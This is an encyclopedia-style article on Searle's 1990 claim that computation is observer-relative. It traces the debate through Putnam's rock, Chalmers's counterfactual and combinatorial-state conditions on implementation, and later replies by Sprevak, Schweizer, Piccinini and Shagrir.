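# Searle's claim that computation is observer-relative and syntax is not intrinsic to physics

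## What Searle claimed, and how it differs from the Chinese room

John Searle (1932–2025) was an American philosopher of mind and language who taught at the University of California, Berkeley. In 1990 he argued that nothing is a computer by virtue of its physics alone. A computer works by handling symbols, and on Searle's view a voltage or a nerve impulse counts as a symbol only because somebody treats it as one. He therefore called computation "observer-relative" and said that syntax is not "intrinsic to physics". Syntax here means the formal identity of symbols and the rules for handling them, apart from what the symbols mean. Searle was arguing against a working assumption of cognitive science, that the brain is a digital computer and that research can discover which programs it runs.

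Searle presented the argument as work in progress in *Is the Brain a Digital Computer?* (1990), his presidential address to the Pacific Division of the American Philosophical Association, given in Los Angeles on 30 March 1990. The address became chapter 9 of his book *The Rediscovery of the Mind* (1992). Ronald Endicott (1996), in *Searle, Syntax, and Observer Relativity*, describes the chapter as an almost verbatim reprint, but the few sentences Searle added make it clearer which part of the argument he cares about.

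### Three questions about the brain

Searle begins by separating three questions. Is the brain a digital computer? Is the mind a computer program? Can a digital computer simulate the operations of the brain?

Searle answers yes to the third question, whether a digital computer can simulate the brain's operations, and thinks the answer trivial. By Church's thesis, as he states it, a digital computer can simulate anything that someone can describe precisely enough as a set of steps, and this includes the brain just as it includes the weather or the New York stock market. He answers no to the second question, whether the mind is a computer program, because of his older Chinese room argument. The address is about only the first question, whether the brain is a digital computer, which he treats as the same question as whether brain processes are computational.

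Searle distinguishes three views. Strong AI is the view that having a program is all there is to having a mind. Weak AI is the view that computers can simulate brain and mental processes. Cognitivism is the view that the brain is a digital computer. Searle rejects Strong AI and accepts Weak AI, but he doubts that anyone has said what cognitivism means.

Searle thought cognitivism was still of interest after Strong AI had failed. A person can accept that a mind is more than a program and still hold that mental processes are computations over sentence-like structures in the brain, in what the philosopher Jerry Fodor called a "language of thought". On this view, digital computation explains how the brain processes these inner sentences, but not how they get their meaning. Searle believed that a fairly large number of people held this more modest position.

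Searle was puzzled that both supporters and opponents of cognitivism treated it as an ordinary empirical claim, to be settled the way physiologists settled whether the heart is a pump. He wanted to know first, "What sort of fact about the brain could constitute its being a computer?" As far as he could tell, nobody had done the philosophical work of connecting the mathematical theory of computation to the machines engineers had built.

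### Abstract machines and physical ones

The mathematical theory goes back to Alan Turing, who described the Turing machine in the 1930s. This abstract device has a tape of squares, each holding a symbol such as 0 or 1. The machine reads one square at a time and can rewrite the symbol there or shift the tape one square left or right. A finite list of instructions determines what it does next, given the symbol it is reading and its internal state. Turing also proved that a single "universal" machine can compute anything that any other Turing machine can. According to Searle, this result thrilled young AI researchers because it raised the possibility that the brain is a universal Turing machine.

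Removing the tape leaves a finite-state automaton, which has a finite list of states and rules that determine the next state from the current state and the input. In *What is functionalism?*, the philosopher Ned Block (1996) gives an example with two states, here called A and B, that tracks whether the number of 1s it has received is odd or even.

| Current state | Input | Output | Next state |
|---|---|---|---|
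| A | 1 | "Odd" | B |
| B | 1 | "Even" | A |

The machine starts in state A. The first 1 makes it output "Odd" and move to B, and the second makes it output "Even" and move back to A. Block stresses that the table completely defines the two states. To be in A is to be in the first of two states related in these ways to each other and to the inputs and outputs, and nothing in the table concerns what the machine is made of.

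Implementation is the relation between an abstract machine like this and a physical system that carries it out. For example, we can map a lamp with a push button onto the machine by treating the dark lamp as state A, the lit lamp as state B, a press of the button as the input 1, lighting up as the output "Odd" and going dark as "Even". Each press then produces the next state and output listed in the table. This is enough for implementation on the most permissive view, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computation in Physical Systems* (2010) discusses as the simple mapping account. On that view, a system performs a computation whenever someone can pair its physical states with the formal states so that the physical transitions mirror the formal ones.

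The description of the lamp relies heavily on the words "let" and "count as". Perhaps they only record a convenient choice of labels for something the lamp does anyway, or perhaps, as Searle holds, the labelling is part of what makes the lamp an odd-even counter.

### Voltages, cats and carburetors

Gears or transistors would have worked as well as the lamp. One program can run on many kinds of physical material, which philosophers call multiple realizability. Searle took two of his examples from an early version of a chapter by Block. The later version, *The Mind as the Software of the Brain*, describes several ways to build an AND gate, a component with two inputs and one output that is 1 when both inputs are 1 and 0 otherwise.

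The first is an electrical gate whose inputs and output can each be at 4 volts or 7 volts. The output is 4 volts when both inputs are at 4 volts, and 7 volts otherwise. Which function the gate computes depends on which voltage counts as 1.

| Input voltages | Output voltage | If 4 volts is 1 | If 4 volts is 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 and 4 | 4 | 1, 1 gives 1 | 0, 0 gives 0 |
| 4 and 7 | 7 | 1, 0 gives 0 | 0, 1 gives 1 |
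| 7 and 4 | 7 | 0, 1 gives 0 | 1, 0 gives 1 |
| 7 and 7 | 7 | 0, 0 gives 0 | 1, 1 gives 1 |

The device is an AND gate on the first reading and an OR gate on the second. An OR gate gives a 1 when at least one input is 1. The circuit and its voltages are the same in both columns.

Block's other gate uses animals instead of electricity. A leashed cat faces two mice in cages. If only one mouse comes out, the cat does not strain hard enough to pull the leash. If both come out, it strains hard enough to lift a gate, which lets a third mouse reach some cheese. If a fed mouse counts as 1 and a hungry mouse as 0, this is also an AND gate. Block takes this to show "the irrelevance of hardware realization to computational description". Searle also cites the cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn's remark that a group of pigeons could be trained to peck as a Turing machine. Searle observes that cognitivists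 report such results with delight, and he thinks they ought to be worried by them.

They answer that things of any functional kind can be made of different materials. A carburetor is whatever mixes fuel and air for an engine, and it can be brass or steel. Searle accepts this about carburetors but denies that computation works the same way. Brass and steel devices both count as carburetors because they produce the same physical effect, so only materials that can produce that effect will work. The two AND gates have no such effect in common. One produces a voltage and the other feeds a mouse, and they match only when 0s and 1s are assigned to their states. On Searle's account, physics matters to a computer only because it must permit that assignment and the right transitions between the assigned states.

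A cognitivist could object that the two gates do share something physical, a pattern of causes and effects. Searle considers a version of this objection, in which the 0s and 1s are just shorthand and the real subject is systems with discrete physical states and transitions between them. He replies that a physical state is a computational state only relative to a role or interpretation that someone has assigned to it. This reply restates his view more than it argues for it, and his critics have pressed him hardest on this point.

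### The argument in four steps

Searle explains the contrast between intrinsic and observer-relative features most fully in the book. He defines an intrinsic feature as one that exists whatever any observer thinks or does, and an observer-relative feature as one that exists only in relation to people who use or regard a thing in some way. A bathtub would keep its mass if everyone died, but it is a bathtub only because users give it that function. There is a natural science that deals with mass, but none that deals with bathtubs. Observer-relative features are still not arbitrary, because some objects are much better suited to bathing than others.

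With that distinction in hand, the core of the argument is short. Searle closes the address with a summary in eight steps. The last four concern explanation, and whether cognitivists smuggle in an imaginary user inside the brain. The first four run, in paraphrase:

1. The standard textbook definition of computation is syntactic: to compute is to manipulate symbols.
2. Physics does not supply a definition of "symbol" or of "same symbol". Every individual symbol is a physical thing, but no physical feature makes it a symbol. Syntax, then, is not intrinsic to physics.
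3. It follows that people assign computation to physical processes and do not discover it in them. Syntax and symbols are observer-relative.
4. Nobody, therefore, could discover that the brain or anything else is intrinsically a digital computer, although anyone could give it a computational interpretation.

Step 2 is easy to support. Block, who is not trying to support Searle, replaces every "e" in part of a sentence with a percent sign, and readers have little trouble working out which letter the sign stands for, so a mark's shape does not determine which symbol it is. Conversely, the same 4-volt state can serve as a 1 or as a 0.

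The move from step 2 to step 3 is harder to justify. Block explains the percent sign by saying that function gives a symbol its identity, and a system might have a function whether or not anyone interprets it. Endicott objects that Searle uses "intrinsic" in different senses. Sometimes a feature is intrinsic to physics if physical facts are enough to determine it, sometimes if physical terms are enough to define it, and most often if it is real rather than "as if". Step 2 concerns definition, while step 3 concerns what is real. Many features have no definition in physical terms but do not depend on an observer, so Searle needs a further reason to think that symbols do.

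### Two consequences, one of them deeper

Searle draws two consequences from the syntactic definition of computation, and much of the later literature conflates them. The first is universal realizability. If being a digital computer requires only an assignment of 0s and 1s, then everything is a digital computer, since anyone can describe anything in those terms. Searle makes his well-known remark that the wall behind him is running the word processor WordStar in this context. The second consequence, which he introduces with the words "Worse yet", is that syntax is not intrinsic to physics.

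Both consequences would undermine cognitivism, for different reasons. Cognitivism was supposed to help explain how the brain produces mental phenomena. If the first consequence, universal realizability, holds, then the stomach, the solar system and the state of Kansas are digital computers too, and calling the brain a digital computer doesn't help explain how it does this. In the address, Searle thinks it "probably possible" to block universal realizability with a stricter definition of computation, for instance one that requires the right causal relations among program states. In the book he goes further and writes that he does not consider universal realizability a serious problem.

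A stricter definition would not remove the second consequence. Fewer things could serve as computers, but they would still be computers only relative to someone's assignment. Similarly, very few objects can serve as bathtubs, but being a bathtub is still observer-relative. John Preston, in *From Observer-Relativity to Assignment-Dependence*, therefore treats the two as separate arguments, a "trivialisation" argument and an "observer-relativity" argument, and considers the second more fundamental.

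Searle's own four steps do not include universal realizability as a premise. He treats it as a symptom of the deeper point, so an opponent who shows that the wall is not running WordStar must still answer the four steps. *Searle's Argument*, a teaching text from Texas A&M University-Corpus Christi, reverses this order by taking universal realizability as a premise and deriving from it that syntax is not intrinsic to physics. On that reconstruction, refuting the WordStar example would remove the support for the rest of the argument.

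### The Chinese room

The Chinese room argument dates from 1980. Searle imagines himself in a room, following written instructions for manipulating Chinese characters so well that people outside take him for a Chinese speaker, although he understands no Chinese. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* gives the narrow conclusion that programming a computer may make it appear to understand language but could not produce real understanding. In Searle's terms, syntax does not yield semantics, or meaning. That argument assumed that a computer at least has syntax. Searle withdrew the assumption in 1990, arguing that physics does not yield syntax either and remarking that he should have seen this ten years earlier. The two claims are independent. Someone could accept that a laptop manipulates symbols while denying that it understands them, which was Searle's own position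 in 1980. According to Preston, the Chinese room, if it succeeds, shows that computation is not sufficient for cognition, whereas the newer argument is supposed to show that it cannot be necessary. The newer argument does not undo the older one, because Searle exempts from observer-relativity the few cases in which a conscious mind performs the computation, and the man in the room, deliberately following his rules, is one of them.

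### A verdict of "no clear sense"

Searle's objection to "the brain is a digital computer" is that it "does not get up to the level of falsehood", and he compares the question to asking whether the brain is an abacus or a book. He warns against reading him as saying that the brain is not a computer. The Texas A&M text comes close to that reading when it gives the conclusion as "Computationalism is not true".

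Searle put the point as a dilemma in a 1990 letter to The New York Review of Books, replying to the evolutionary biologist John Maynard Smith. If the question is whether someone can describe the brain in computational terms, he argued, the answer is trivially yes, because nearly everything can be described that way. If the question is whether the brain is intrinsically a digital computer, he said nobody had yet given it a clear sense. He was more cautious here than in the address, allowing that someone might still do so.

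Maynard Smith attacked the first half of the dilemma. He argued that a computer can simulate anything that obeys physical laws, but that this does not make everything a computer. A computer can simulate digestion, for example, but no one can use a digestive tract to simulate the weather. This is a fair objection to calling everything a computer. It is weaker against the second half of the dilemma, because what people can use a thing for depends on both the thing and its users.

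Searle's verdict that "the brain is intrinsically a digital computer" has no clear sense does not quite fit his analogy. If being a computer is like being a bathtub, the claim should be plainly false, as "this object is intrinsically a bathtub" is. The verdict and the analogy fit together better if the problem is how computation is defined. Computation is observer-relative on the textbook definition, so cognitivists who want the brain's computing to be a discovery need another definition, with a physical criterion for when a system implements a program, and more data about neurons would not supply one.

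## Does a wall run WordStar?

Searle claimed that the wall behind him was running WordStar, a 1980s word processor, because some pattern in the movement of the wall's molecules was isomorphic with the program's formal structure. Isomorphic here means that every state and step of the program has a counterpart in the pattern. He added that a big enough wall is running every program, including any program that the brain runs.

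Searle worded the general claim behind this example differently in his 1990 address and his 1992 book. In the address, he wrote that "for any program there is some sufficiently complex object" that implements it under some description. The book, as quoted in Scheutz's *Do Walls Compute After All?*, reads "for any program and for any sufficiently complex object". The 1990 version requires only one object for each program. A desktop computer running WordStar meets that requirement for WordStar, so the claim doesn't imply that a wall runs it too. The 1992 version covers every sufficiently complex object, including the wall.

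Only the 1992 wording states universal realizability, and it is much easier to refute. One sufficiently complex object that fails to run one program would refute it, whereas an opponent of the 1990 sentence would have to find a program that nothing could run. Neither text explains how complex an object must be to count as sufficiently complex.

Searle also gave no proof. He relied on the amount of activity in a wall, which Sprevak (2012), in *Three Challenges to Chalmers on Computational Implementation*, puts at more than 10^25 atoms in constant motion. Sprevak grants that a sceptic could reasonably ask Searle to show that the wall contains the right pattern. Shagrir mentions an earlier version of the idea from the 1970s, usually credited to Ian Hinckfuss, in which a bucket of water in the sun implements the functional organization of a human being if someone sorts its states suitably.

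### Putnam's rock

In an appendix to his book *Representation and Reality* (1988), the philosopher Hilary Putnam gave a method for finding the pattern. He set out to prove that every ordinary open system implements every finite-state automaton. A system is open if its surroundings can affect it, which is true of nearly everything. In *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?* (1996), the philosopher David Chalmers reconstructs the proof for a rock between 12:00 and 12:07.

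Putnam assumes that the rock is never in the same total physical state twice, because radiation and gravity from its changing surroundings keep acting on it. He divides the seven minutes into one-minute intervals and groups all the total states that the rock passes through in the first minute into an interval state, s1. The later minutes give s2 to s7 in the same way. Since no total state recurs, these interval states do not overlap.

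Putnam then picks an automaton without input that alternates between two states, A and B. He groups the odd-numbered interval states as a, so the rock is in state a whenever it is in s1, s3, s5 or s7. He groups the even-numbered ones as b, then pairs a with A and b with B.

| Minute beginning | 12:00 | 12:01 | 12:02 | 12:03 | 12:04 | 12:05 | 12:06 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interval state of the rock | s1 | s2 | s3 | s4 | s5 | s6 | s7 |
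| Group | a | b | a | b | a | b | a |
| State of the automaton | A | B | A | B | A | B | A |

The rock has now gone through ABABABA, just as the automaton does. The method works for any other automaton without input. For one that cycles through three states, we put s1, s4 and s7 in the first group, s2 and s5 in the second, and s3 and s6 in the third.

Scheutz recounts how the philosopher Jack Copeland applied the same method to Searle's wall. Someone records the contents of a real computer's registers, the small stores inside its processor, while the computer runs WordStar for some number of steps. They then choose a part of the wall to stand for each register and pair the successive states of that part with the register's recorded contents. On this labelling, the wall runs WordStar for as long as the recording lasts.

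Both constructions rely on the simple mapping account, which requires only such a pairing. A possible objection is that the groupings are strange, since s1 and s3 may have only their label in common. Chalmers doesn't press this objection because he sees no objective line between natural and unnatural states that could support it. Sprevak adds that even in an ordinary PC, a single computational state corresponds to various electrical signals in different places.

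Copeland also objected that the other computer did all the computing, and that nobody could have drawn up the labels until it had finished. He added that the labels give no information about what the wall would have done if the run had gone differently. He therefore proposed to allow only labellings that nobody has to construct after the fact and that correctly describe what the system would have done in a different run. Scheutz argues that even under these two requirements, almost every open system implements every finite-state automaton, if we treat the states of the system's boundary as inputs and the states of its interior as the automaton's own. He concludes that an adequate account of implementation was still missing.

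### Clocks, dials and a false prime tester

Chalmers also begins with what the system would have done in other circumstances. He argues that a system implements the step from A to B only if it would go into b if it were in a, however it got there. It is not enough that b followed a on this occasion.

The rock fails this test in two ways. First, if its surroundings had been slightly different after 12:01, it might have ended up in a state that belongs to neither group. Putnam argued that being in a determines the move to b, but his argument takes as given the outside influences on the rock during the following minute, and Chalmers replies that this comes close to assuming the result. Second, Putnam's mapping leaves out states that the automaton never enters on this run. If the automaton's table also contains the steps C to D and D to C, the mapping pairs nothing in the rock with C or D, so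 it captures only one run of the automaton.

Both failures turn out to be easy to repair. Chalmers adds a "clock", a part that reliably passes through a series of states whatever the surroundings do, and a "dial", a part that stays at whatever setting it is given. Write [3,1] for the third clock state with the dial at 1. For the automaton with states A to D, we can then assign the states as follows:

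| | Clock at 1 | Clock at 2 | Clock at 3 | Clock at 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dial at 1 | A | B | A | B |
| Dial at 2 | C | D | C | D |

If the dial is at 1, the system alternates between A and B. If it had been at 2, the system would have alternated between C and D. Every step in the automaton's table, including those that never occur, therefore has a reliable physical counterpart. Since almost any object contains something that can serve as a clock and a dial, Putnam's result still holds almost unchanged for automata without input. Sprevak points out that a wristwatch placed inside the object would be enough. He also notes that Chalmers had earlier expected the requirement about unrealized possibilities to be enough on its own to defeat the triviality arguments.

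Chalmers thinks this result is harmless, because automata without input are too simple to describe a mind. From any given state they can follow only one path, like a wind-up toy, whereas a person would have acted differently if their surroundings had been different.

It is harder to show that a physical system implements an automaton that takes input. Putnam accepted that a rock doesn't have the right inputs and outputs for most automata. He claimed only that anything with the right pattern of inputs and outputs implements every automaton with that pattern. He argued that functionalism would then collapse into behaviorism, because two systems that behave alike would also have the same functional organization. A clock and a dial are not enough to establish Putnam's claim about implementation, because a clock goes through the same states whatever the input.

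The situation changes if the object has a memory, meaning a part that goes into a different state for every possible sequence of inputs, such as a tape that records them. Chalmers compares two automata that output zero whatever number they receive. One does so directly, while the other first works out at length whether the number is prime. If the first device has a memory and a dial, we can pair each recorded sequence of inputs with the state that the prime tester would have reached after that sequence. All the required conditionals then hold, so the first device counts as a prime tester, even though whoever draws up the mapping has to do all the arithmetic. Chalmers finds this result counterintuitive but accepts that it follows for finite-state automata.

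### Automata with parts

Chalmers argues that the problem arises because each state of a finite-state automaton is a single item with no internal structure. The brain has billions of parts that affect one another. He therefore turns to combinatorial-state automata, in which a state is a list of parts, [S1, S2, ..., Sn], and each part takes one of a finite number of values. The next value of each part can depend on the current values of all the parts and on the input.

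To implement a combinatorial-state automaton, a physical system must have a separate region for each part of the automaton's state. The regions must affect one another as the rules require for every combination of values, including those that never occur. Three parts with two values each give eight combinations, and twenty such parts give more than a million. Far fewer physical systems implement combinatorial-state automata than finite-state automata, although finite-state automata can compute everything that combinatorial-state automata can.

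Chalmers shows this by trying to build a fake implementation of an automaton with three parts. He uses a system with three regions that each keep a record of past inputs. If the regions contain the records a, b and c, an input I changes them to aI, bI and cI, where aI is the record a with I added at the end. This system fails to implement the automaton because the automaton's rules will almost certainly make the next value of the first part depend on the other two parts, but the first region changes to aI whatever the other two contain.

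The fake version works only if each of the three regions records everything that was in all three. If the regions hold a, b and c, an input I changes each region's record to abcI, so the records roughly triple in length at every step. After 100 steps they are 3^100 (about 5 × 10^47) times longer. Such a system would soon be larger than the known universe. An automaton that could describe a mind would have many more than three parts, and Chalmers estimates that a fake version of it would reach that size within a fraction of a second of the brain's activity.

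Chalmers concludes that the wall almost certainly doesn't run WordStar. WordStar displays a different letter for each key, so a wall that ran it would need parts that respond correctly to every key, including keys nobody presses. He holds that implementation is objective, but grants that one system usually implements several automata at once.

Chalmers admits two gaps in this account. First, the ever-growing fake still meets his conditions. It could hardly exist in our universe, but he thinks a good definition would exclude it. Requiring one uniform mechanism behind each formal step might do so, but he doesn't work out how to state that requirement. Second, the demand for separate regions excludes some real computers, because a computer with virtual memory can store the same item in different physical places at different times. Yet if Chalmers dropped the demand altogether, anything that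 implemented the matching finite-state automaton would also implement the combinatorial one, and the false prime tester would qualify again.

### Do unused possibilities matter to experience?

Chalmers's defence depends on what a system would have done in other circumstances. Mark Bishop (2002), in *Counterfactuals cannot count*, replies that such possibilities can't affect conscious experience. He claims that over a limited period, with the inputs known in advance, any open system can match the sequence of states that an automaton actually goes through. He doesn't claim that a rock implements a whole automaton with inputs.

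Bishop illustrates this with a machine described by Turing, a wheel that clicks round through three positions unless a brake holds it still. At each position, the wheel can either move on or stay put, depending on the brake. If we know that the brake will stay off, the wheel can follow only one path, and Putnam's method can reproduce it.

Suppose a robot's program gives it an experience of red when it looks at a red square. At each branch in the program, we delete the path the robot doesn't take, until only the path it was going to follow anyway remains. If the experience faded along the way, deleting something the robot never used would have changed what it felt. Bishop finds this incredible and concludes that the experience survives. On his view, if running a program gives the robot experiences, then every open physical system has them too.

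Chalmers objected that the stripped-down robot is no longer sensitive to its input and is therefore just a clockwork toy. Bishop answers by imagining the original robot with a damaged camera link, so that the memory holding the image always contains a red square. The robot no longer responds to what is in front of it, but its program and the data it reads are the same as before, so its experience should be too. This answer is weaker than it looks, because the damaged robot would still respond differently if its image memory contained something else. Chalmers makes the same point about people whose senses don't work, since their brains would still respond if something stimulated them beyond the sense organs.

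The deletion argument is harder to dismiss. Chalmers mentions that the philosopher Tim Maudlin raised a similar problem in 1989, but leaves it for another occasion. However, deletion only leaves a robot with one path, in which each state still reliably causes the next. To extend the argument to a rock, Bishop also needs the premise that the hardware makes no difference as long as some mapping yields the right sequence, which Chalmers denies. The argument is also about experience. Someone could accept that the stripped-down robot still sees red but deny that it is running the original program, so Bishop gives no reason to think that the wall runs WordStar.

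### The price of a stricter account

Sprevak doubts that combinatorial-state automata solve the problem. He points out that a list of values can be encoded as a single number, for example by using the values as exponents of successive primes, so that [2, 1, 3] becomes 2² × 3¹ × 5³, or 1,500. A combinatorial-state automaton then looks like a finite-state automaton in a different notation. The only remaining difference is that the combinatorial-state automaton requires independent physical parts, and Sprevak argues that occupying separate regions is neither necessary nor sufficient for independence.

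Separate regions for each value are not necessary, because a machine could store several values in one place as signals of different frequencies. To show that they are not sufficient, Sprevak divides an object into neighbouring regions. Each region is an open system, so by Putnam's method it implements any automaton we like. We can count whatever happens at the shared borders as the inputs and outputs that connect the regions, and the whole object then goes through the right lists of values. Sprevak says it is not hard to extend this to what the object would have done in other circumstances, but he doesn't do so. The objection is therefore incomplete, because Chalmers's fake implementation became unmanageably large when it had to cover those circumstances.

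Sprevak wants an account of implementation to be clear, to block the triviality arguments, and to avoid any appeal to minds, since cognitive science is supposed to explain minds through computation. He thinks any two of these are fairly easy to achieve together, but all three are hard. The simple mapping account is clear and doesn't mention minds, but it implies that the rock computes. We could exclude the rock by counting only the mappings that suit our interests, but then computation would depend on us, as Searle said it did.

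Schweizer (2019), in *Triviality Arguments Reconsidered*, avoids this cost by keeping the simple mapping account and accepting its consequences. He reconstructs the triviality argument as follows:

1. A bucket of water has no mind.
2. Implementing the right formal structure is fundamental to the brain's being a cognitive system.
3. Suppose that this structure is some advanced version of Fodor's language of thought.
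4. By the simple mapping account, the bucket implements that structure too.
5. Anything that implements the right structure has a mind.

The bucket would then have a mind, which contradicts the first premise. Most defenders of computational theories reject step 4. Schweizer rejects step 5, answering "Yes, and so what?" to the claim that the bucket implements the same structure as the brain.

For Schweizer, a computational theory of the brain is justified by predicting behavior and by matching the causal pathways that neuroscientists find. A bucket does nothing that needs a cognitive explanation. He compares this to modelling a Coke machine, where the inputs have to be real coins and the outputs real cans. These restrictions come from what we are trying to explain, not from the nature of computation. Schweizer agrees with Searle that computation is not intrinsic to physical systems. His solution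 is therefore available to cognitive scientists who use computation to explain what people can do, but not to anyone who believes that the right program is enough for a mind.

In *The Physical Signature of Computation* (2024), Neal Anderson and Gualtiero Piccinini instead set stricter conditions on the mapping. Kersten's review of the book, *Neal Anderson & Gualtiero Piccinini, The Physical Signature of Computation* (2026), explains their "robust mapping account". The physical states must map onto the computational ones, and lawful physical changes must correspond to every computational step. A mapping that meets only these conditions gives a "weak" description. For a "robust" description, the physical states must also carry as much information about the course of the computation as the computational states do. A description is "strong" if someone can also use the system to compute, as people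 use electronic computers.

Anderson and Piccinini apply this scheme to a construction like Chalmers's and classify the construction as weak because it fails the condition on information. The clock and dial suggest why, since the clock state [3,1] determines both that the automaton is in A and how many steps it has taken, while A alone doesn't determine the number of steps. The condition therefore targets the extra physical detail that Putnam's groupings hide. It doesn't refer to users, who come in only at the "strong" level.

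### Searle's concession

Searle thought that a repair of this kind could probably block universal realizability. In his 1990 address, he acknowledged that people who program and build computers blame universal realizability on an oddity in Turing's original definition of computation, and don't believe that real computing has it. He cited Brian Smith, Vinod Goel and John Batali, who had suggested in unpublished work that a more realistic definition would emphasize causal relations among program states, whether people can program and control the mechanism, and its place in the real world. Chalmers's conditions develop the causal requirement in detail.

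Searle denied that a tighter definition of computation would help cognitivism, because his four-step argument doesn't depend on the wall. Chalmers rejects the wall example "whether or not computational properties are intrinsic to physics". With a tighter definition, the two could agree that the wall is not running WordStar and still disagree about whether a laptop runs it by virtue of physics alone.

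## Does being a computer depend on an observer?

Even if Chalmers is right that the wall runs no program, Searle's main argument still stands, because it doesn't depend on the wall example. Searle starts from the premise that no physical property makes something a symbol, or makes two things the same symbol, and concludes that people assign computation to physical systems.

Searle needs more than the fact that physics does not define syntax to show that syntax depends on an observer. Physics has no definition of "predator" either, yet foxes were predators before anyone classified them. He therefore has to show that symbols, like furniture and unlike predators, depend on how people use or regard them.

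### The chair and the text editor

Searle sets no limits in advance on the patterns nature might contain, and he accepts that researchers could find a pattern of events in his brain that was isomorphic to running vi, the text editor on his computer. He denies that this pattern would amount to the brain running vi. To call something a computation, he writes, is "to say something more than that a pattern of physical events is occurring", because an agent must also assign the pattern a computational interpretation.

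Searle compares this with chairs. An explorer might find a rock that is shaped like a chair and comfortable to sit on, but the rock would not function as a chair until someone used it or regarded it as one.

This admission narrows the dispute. Chalmers's conditions for implementation also describe a pattern, although a demanding one that includes what the system would do with other inputs. Searle could grant that a laptop, and even a brain, meets these conditions. He and Chalmers would still disagree about what "functioning as" a computation adds to the pattern.

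One plausible answer for chairs is that using an object as a chair gives it a purpose, which it can then fail to serve. A rock with a crumbling seat is a bad chair, but nothing is wrong with it as a rock. Similarly, a circuit that outputs 0 volts where its design calls for 5 still obeys the laws of physics, and it makes an error only relative to what it was supposed to compute. Searle puts more weight on interpretation, the need for someone to decide which physical states are the 0s and which are the 1s. That involves two separate decisions, which don't support his argument equally well.

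### Relabelling and regrouping

In *On Two Different Kinds of Computational Indeterminacy*, Papayannopoulos, Fresco and Shagrir distinguish two choices that philosophers had usually treated as one. Relabelling changes what each group of physical states stands for but leaves the groups intact, while regrouping changes which physical states count as the same.

Block's gate is AND or OR depending on whether we count 4 or 7 volts as 1. Such relabelling also works for arithmetic. Suppose a device adds the numbers that its inputs stand for. If we instead take each state that stood for x to stand for 2^x, the same device multiplies.

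| Inputs, first labelling | Output (sum) | Same inputs, second labelling | Same output (product) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 1 | 1 | 1 and 2 | 2 |
| 1 and 2 | 3 | 2 and 4 | 8 |
| 2 and 3 | 5 | 4 and 8 | 32 |

Slide rules exploit this. The user physically adds two lengths, but the markings follow a logarithmic scale, so the result reads as a product.

Shagrir (2022) illustrates regrouping in *The Nature of Physical Computation* with a gate that has three voltage ranges: low (0–3 volts), medium (4–6) and high (7–10). The gate outputs high if both inputs are high, low if both are low, and medium otherwise. The order of the inputs makes no difference, so a table of its behavior needs only six rows.

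| Inputs | Output | If low and medium count as 0 | If medium and high count as 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| low, low | low | 0, 0 gives 0 | 0, 0 gives 0 |
| low, medium | medium | 0, 0 gives 0 | 0, 1 gives 1 |
| low, high | medium | 0, 1 gives 0 | 0, 1 gives 1 |
| medium, medium | medium | 0, 0 gives 0 | 1, 1 gives 1 |
| medium, high | medium | 0, 1 gives 0 | 1, 1 gives 1 |
| high, high | high | 1, 1 gives 1 | 1, 1 gives 1 |

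The gate is AND on the first grouping and OR on the second. Low and medium are the same symbol in one column and different symbols in the other, so regrouping suggests that physics doesn't determine when two states are the same symbol. Relabelling bears on a different part of Searle's first premise, because it suggests that physics doesn't determine which symbol a state is.

The gate differs from the wall because both groupings use the same voltages in the same places and hold for every possible input, so it meets the kind of conditions that Chalmers set. Shagrir also shows that the effect carries over to larger machines. Block describes a simple adder made of an AND gate and an XOR gate (an XOR gate outputs 1 when exactly one input is 1). Given 1 and 1, the adder produces 10, which is two in binary. The adder could be built from three-voltage gates so that, when the voltages are regrouped,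 it consists of two OR gates and produces 11 from the same inputs. Shagrir doesn't claim that every physical system can be regrouped like this.

### Several computations at once

Chalmers accepts that computational descriptions are observer-relative in a weak sense. When a system implements several automata, an observer can choose which one to describe, but that choice doesn't affect which ones the system implements. On this view, the three-voltage gate is always both an AND gate and an OR gate, just as a crowd has both an age distribution and a height distribution regardless of which one a statistician plots.

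Chalmers disputes the step from "we choose the description" to "we assign the computation". His reply deals well with regrouping but is less decisive against Searle's view as a whole. Searle had already allowed that patterns are there to be found, and a gate that satisfies two truth tables contains two patterns. They disagree about whether such a pattern, with the right causes behind it, is enough to implement a computation, as Chalmers holds, or whether an agent must also assign the computation, as Searle thinks.

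Another reply is that a claim about computation is incomplete until we specify a mapping from physical states to formal ones, just as a claim about motion needs a frame of reference and a claim about meaning needs a language. A passenger asleep on a train is at rest relative to the seat and moving relative to the track, but neither fact depends on an observer. The word "gift" means a present in English and poison in German, but it can't mean whatever we like. Likewise, whether an object runs a program is a fact once we specify the mapping, and a mapping is no more an observer than a frame of reference is.

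The reply also argues that Searle's position is incoherent. If an object runs a program outright whenever someone could find a suitable mapping, then the 5-volt state of a gate is both a 1 and a 0. But the states of a computing machine must exclude one another, so a machine in several of them at once would not be running any program, and even an ordinary PC would compute nothing.

Searle can avoid this charge because he usually says that an object is a computer "under that description", which makes the mapping part of the claim. His position then looks much more like the ordinary view of motion, and he needs a separate reason to think that only an agent can supply the mapping.

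### Which voltages count as the same digit

Piccinini rejects the premise that being the same symbol has no physical basis. *Computation without Representation* (Piccinini 2008) argues that functional properties make a computational state the state it is, and that a mechanistic explanation specifies these properties without mentioning meaning. Chirimuuta opposes this approach as an account of the brain, but *The Case Against Medium Independence* (Chirimuuta 2024) quotes a statement of it that describes the internal states of a digital system as "simply states that the physical system can distinguish from one another".

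Here, distinguishing two states just means responding to them differently. If a gate produces the same output whether an input is at 4.8 or 5.1 volts, the two voltages are the same digit for that gate. This test doesn't require an observer to decide anything, and it gives three digits for the three-voltage gate. Replacing a low input with a medium one changes the output when the other input is low, and replacing a medium input with a high one changes it when the other input is high.

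According to Shagrir, the philosophers Joe Dewhurst and Dimitri Coelho Mollo accept this result. They hold that the gate's computational identity lies in its basic three-way structure, and that AND and OR are further descriptions of it. Shagrir objects that this view puts machines that belong to the same computational kind into different kinds. Suppose a factory makes sensors that all do their job by computing the same function, and an engineer finds that some have an extra stable voltage. On the three-way view, those sensors would compute something different from the rest, even though the extra voltage plays no part in their job.

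Piccinini looks at what the gate is connected to. If only a high output moves a robot's arm, then low and medium have the same effect and the gate is AND. Shagrir replies that the arm might move a little on medium and a lot on high. We would then have to decide whether a small movement counts as a movement, which raises the original problem again.

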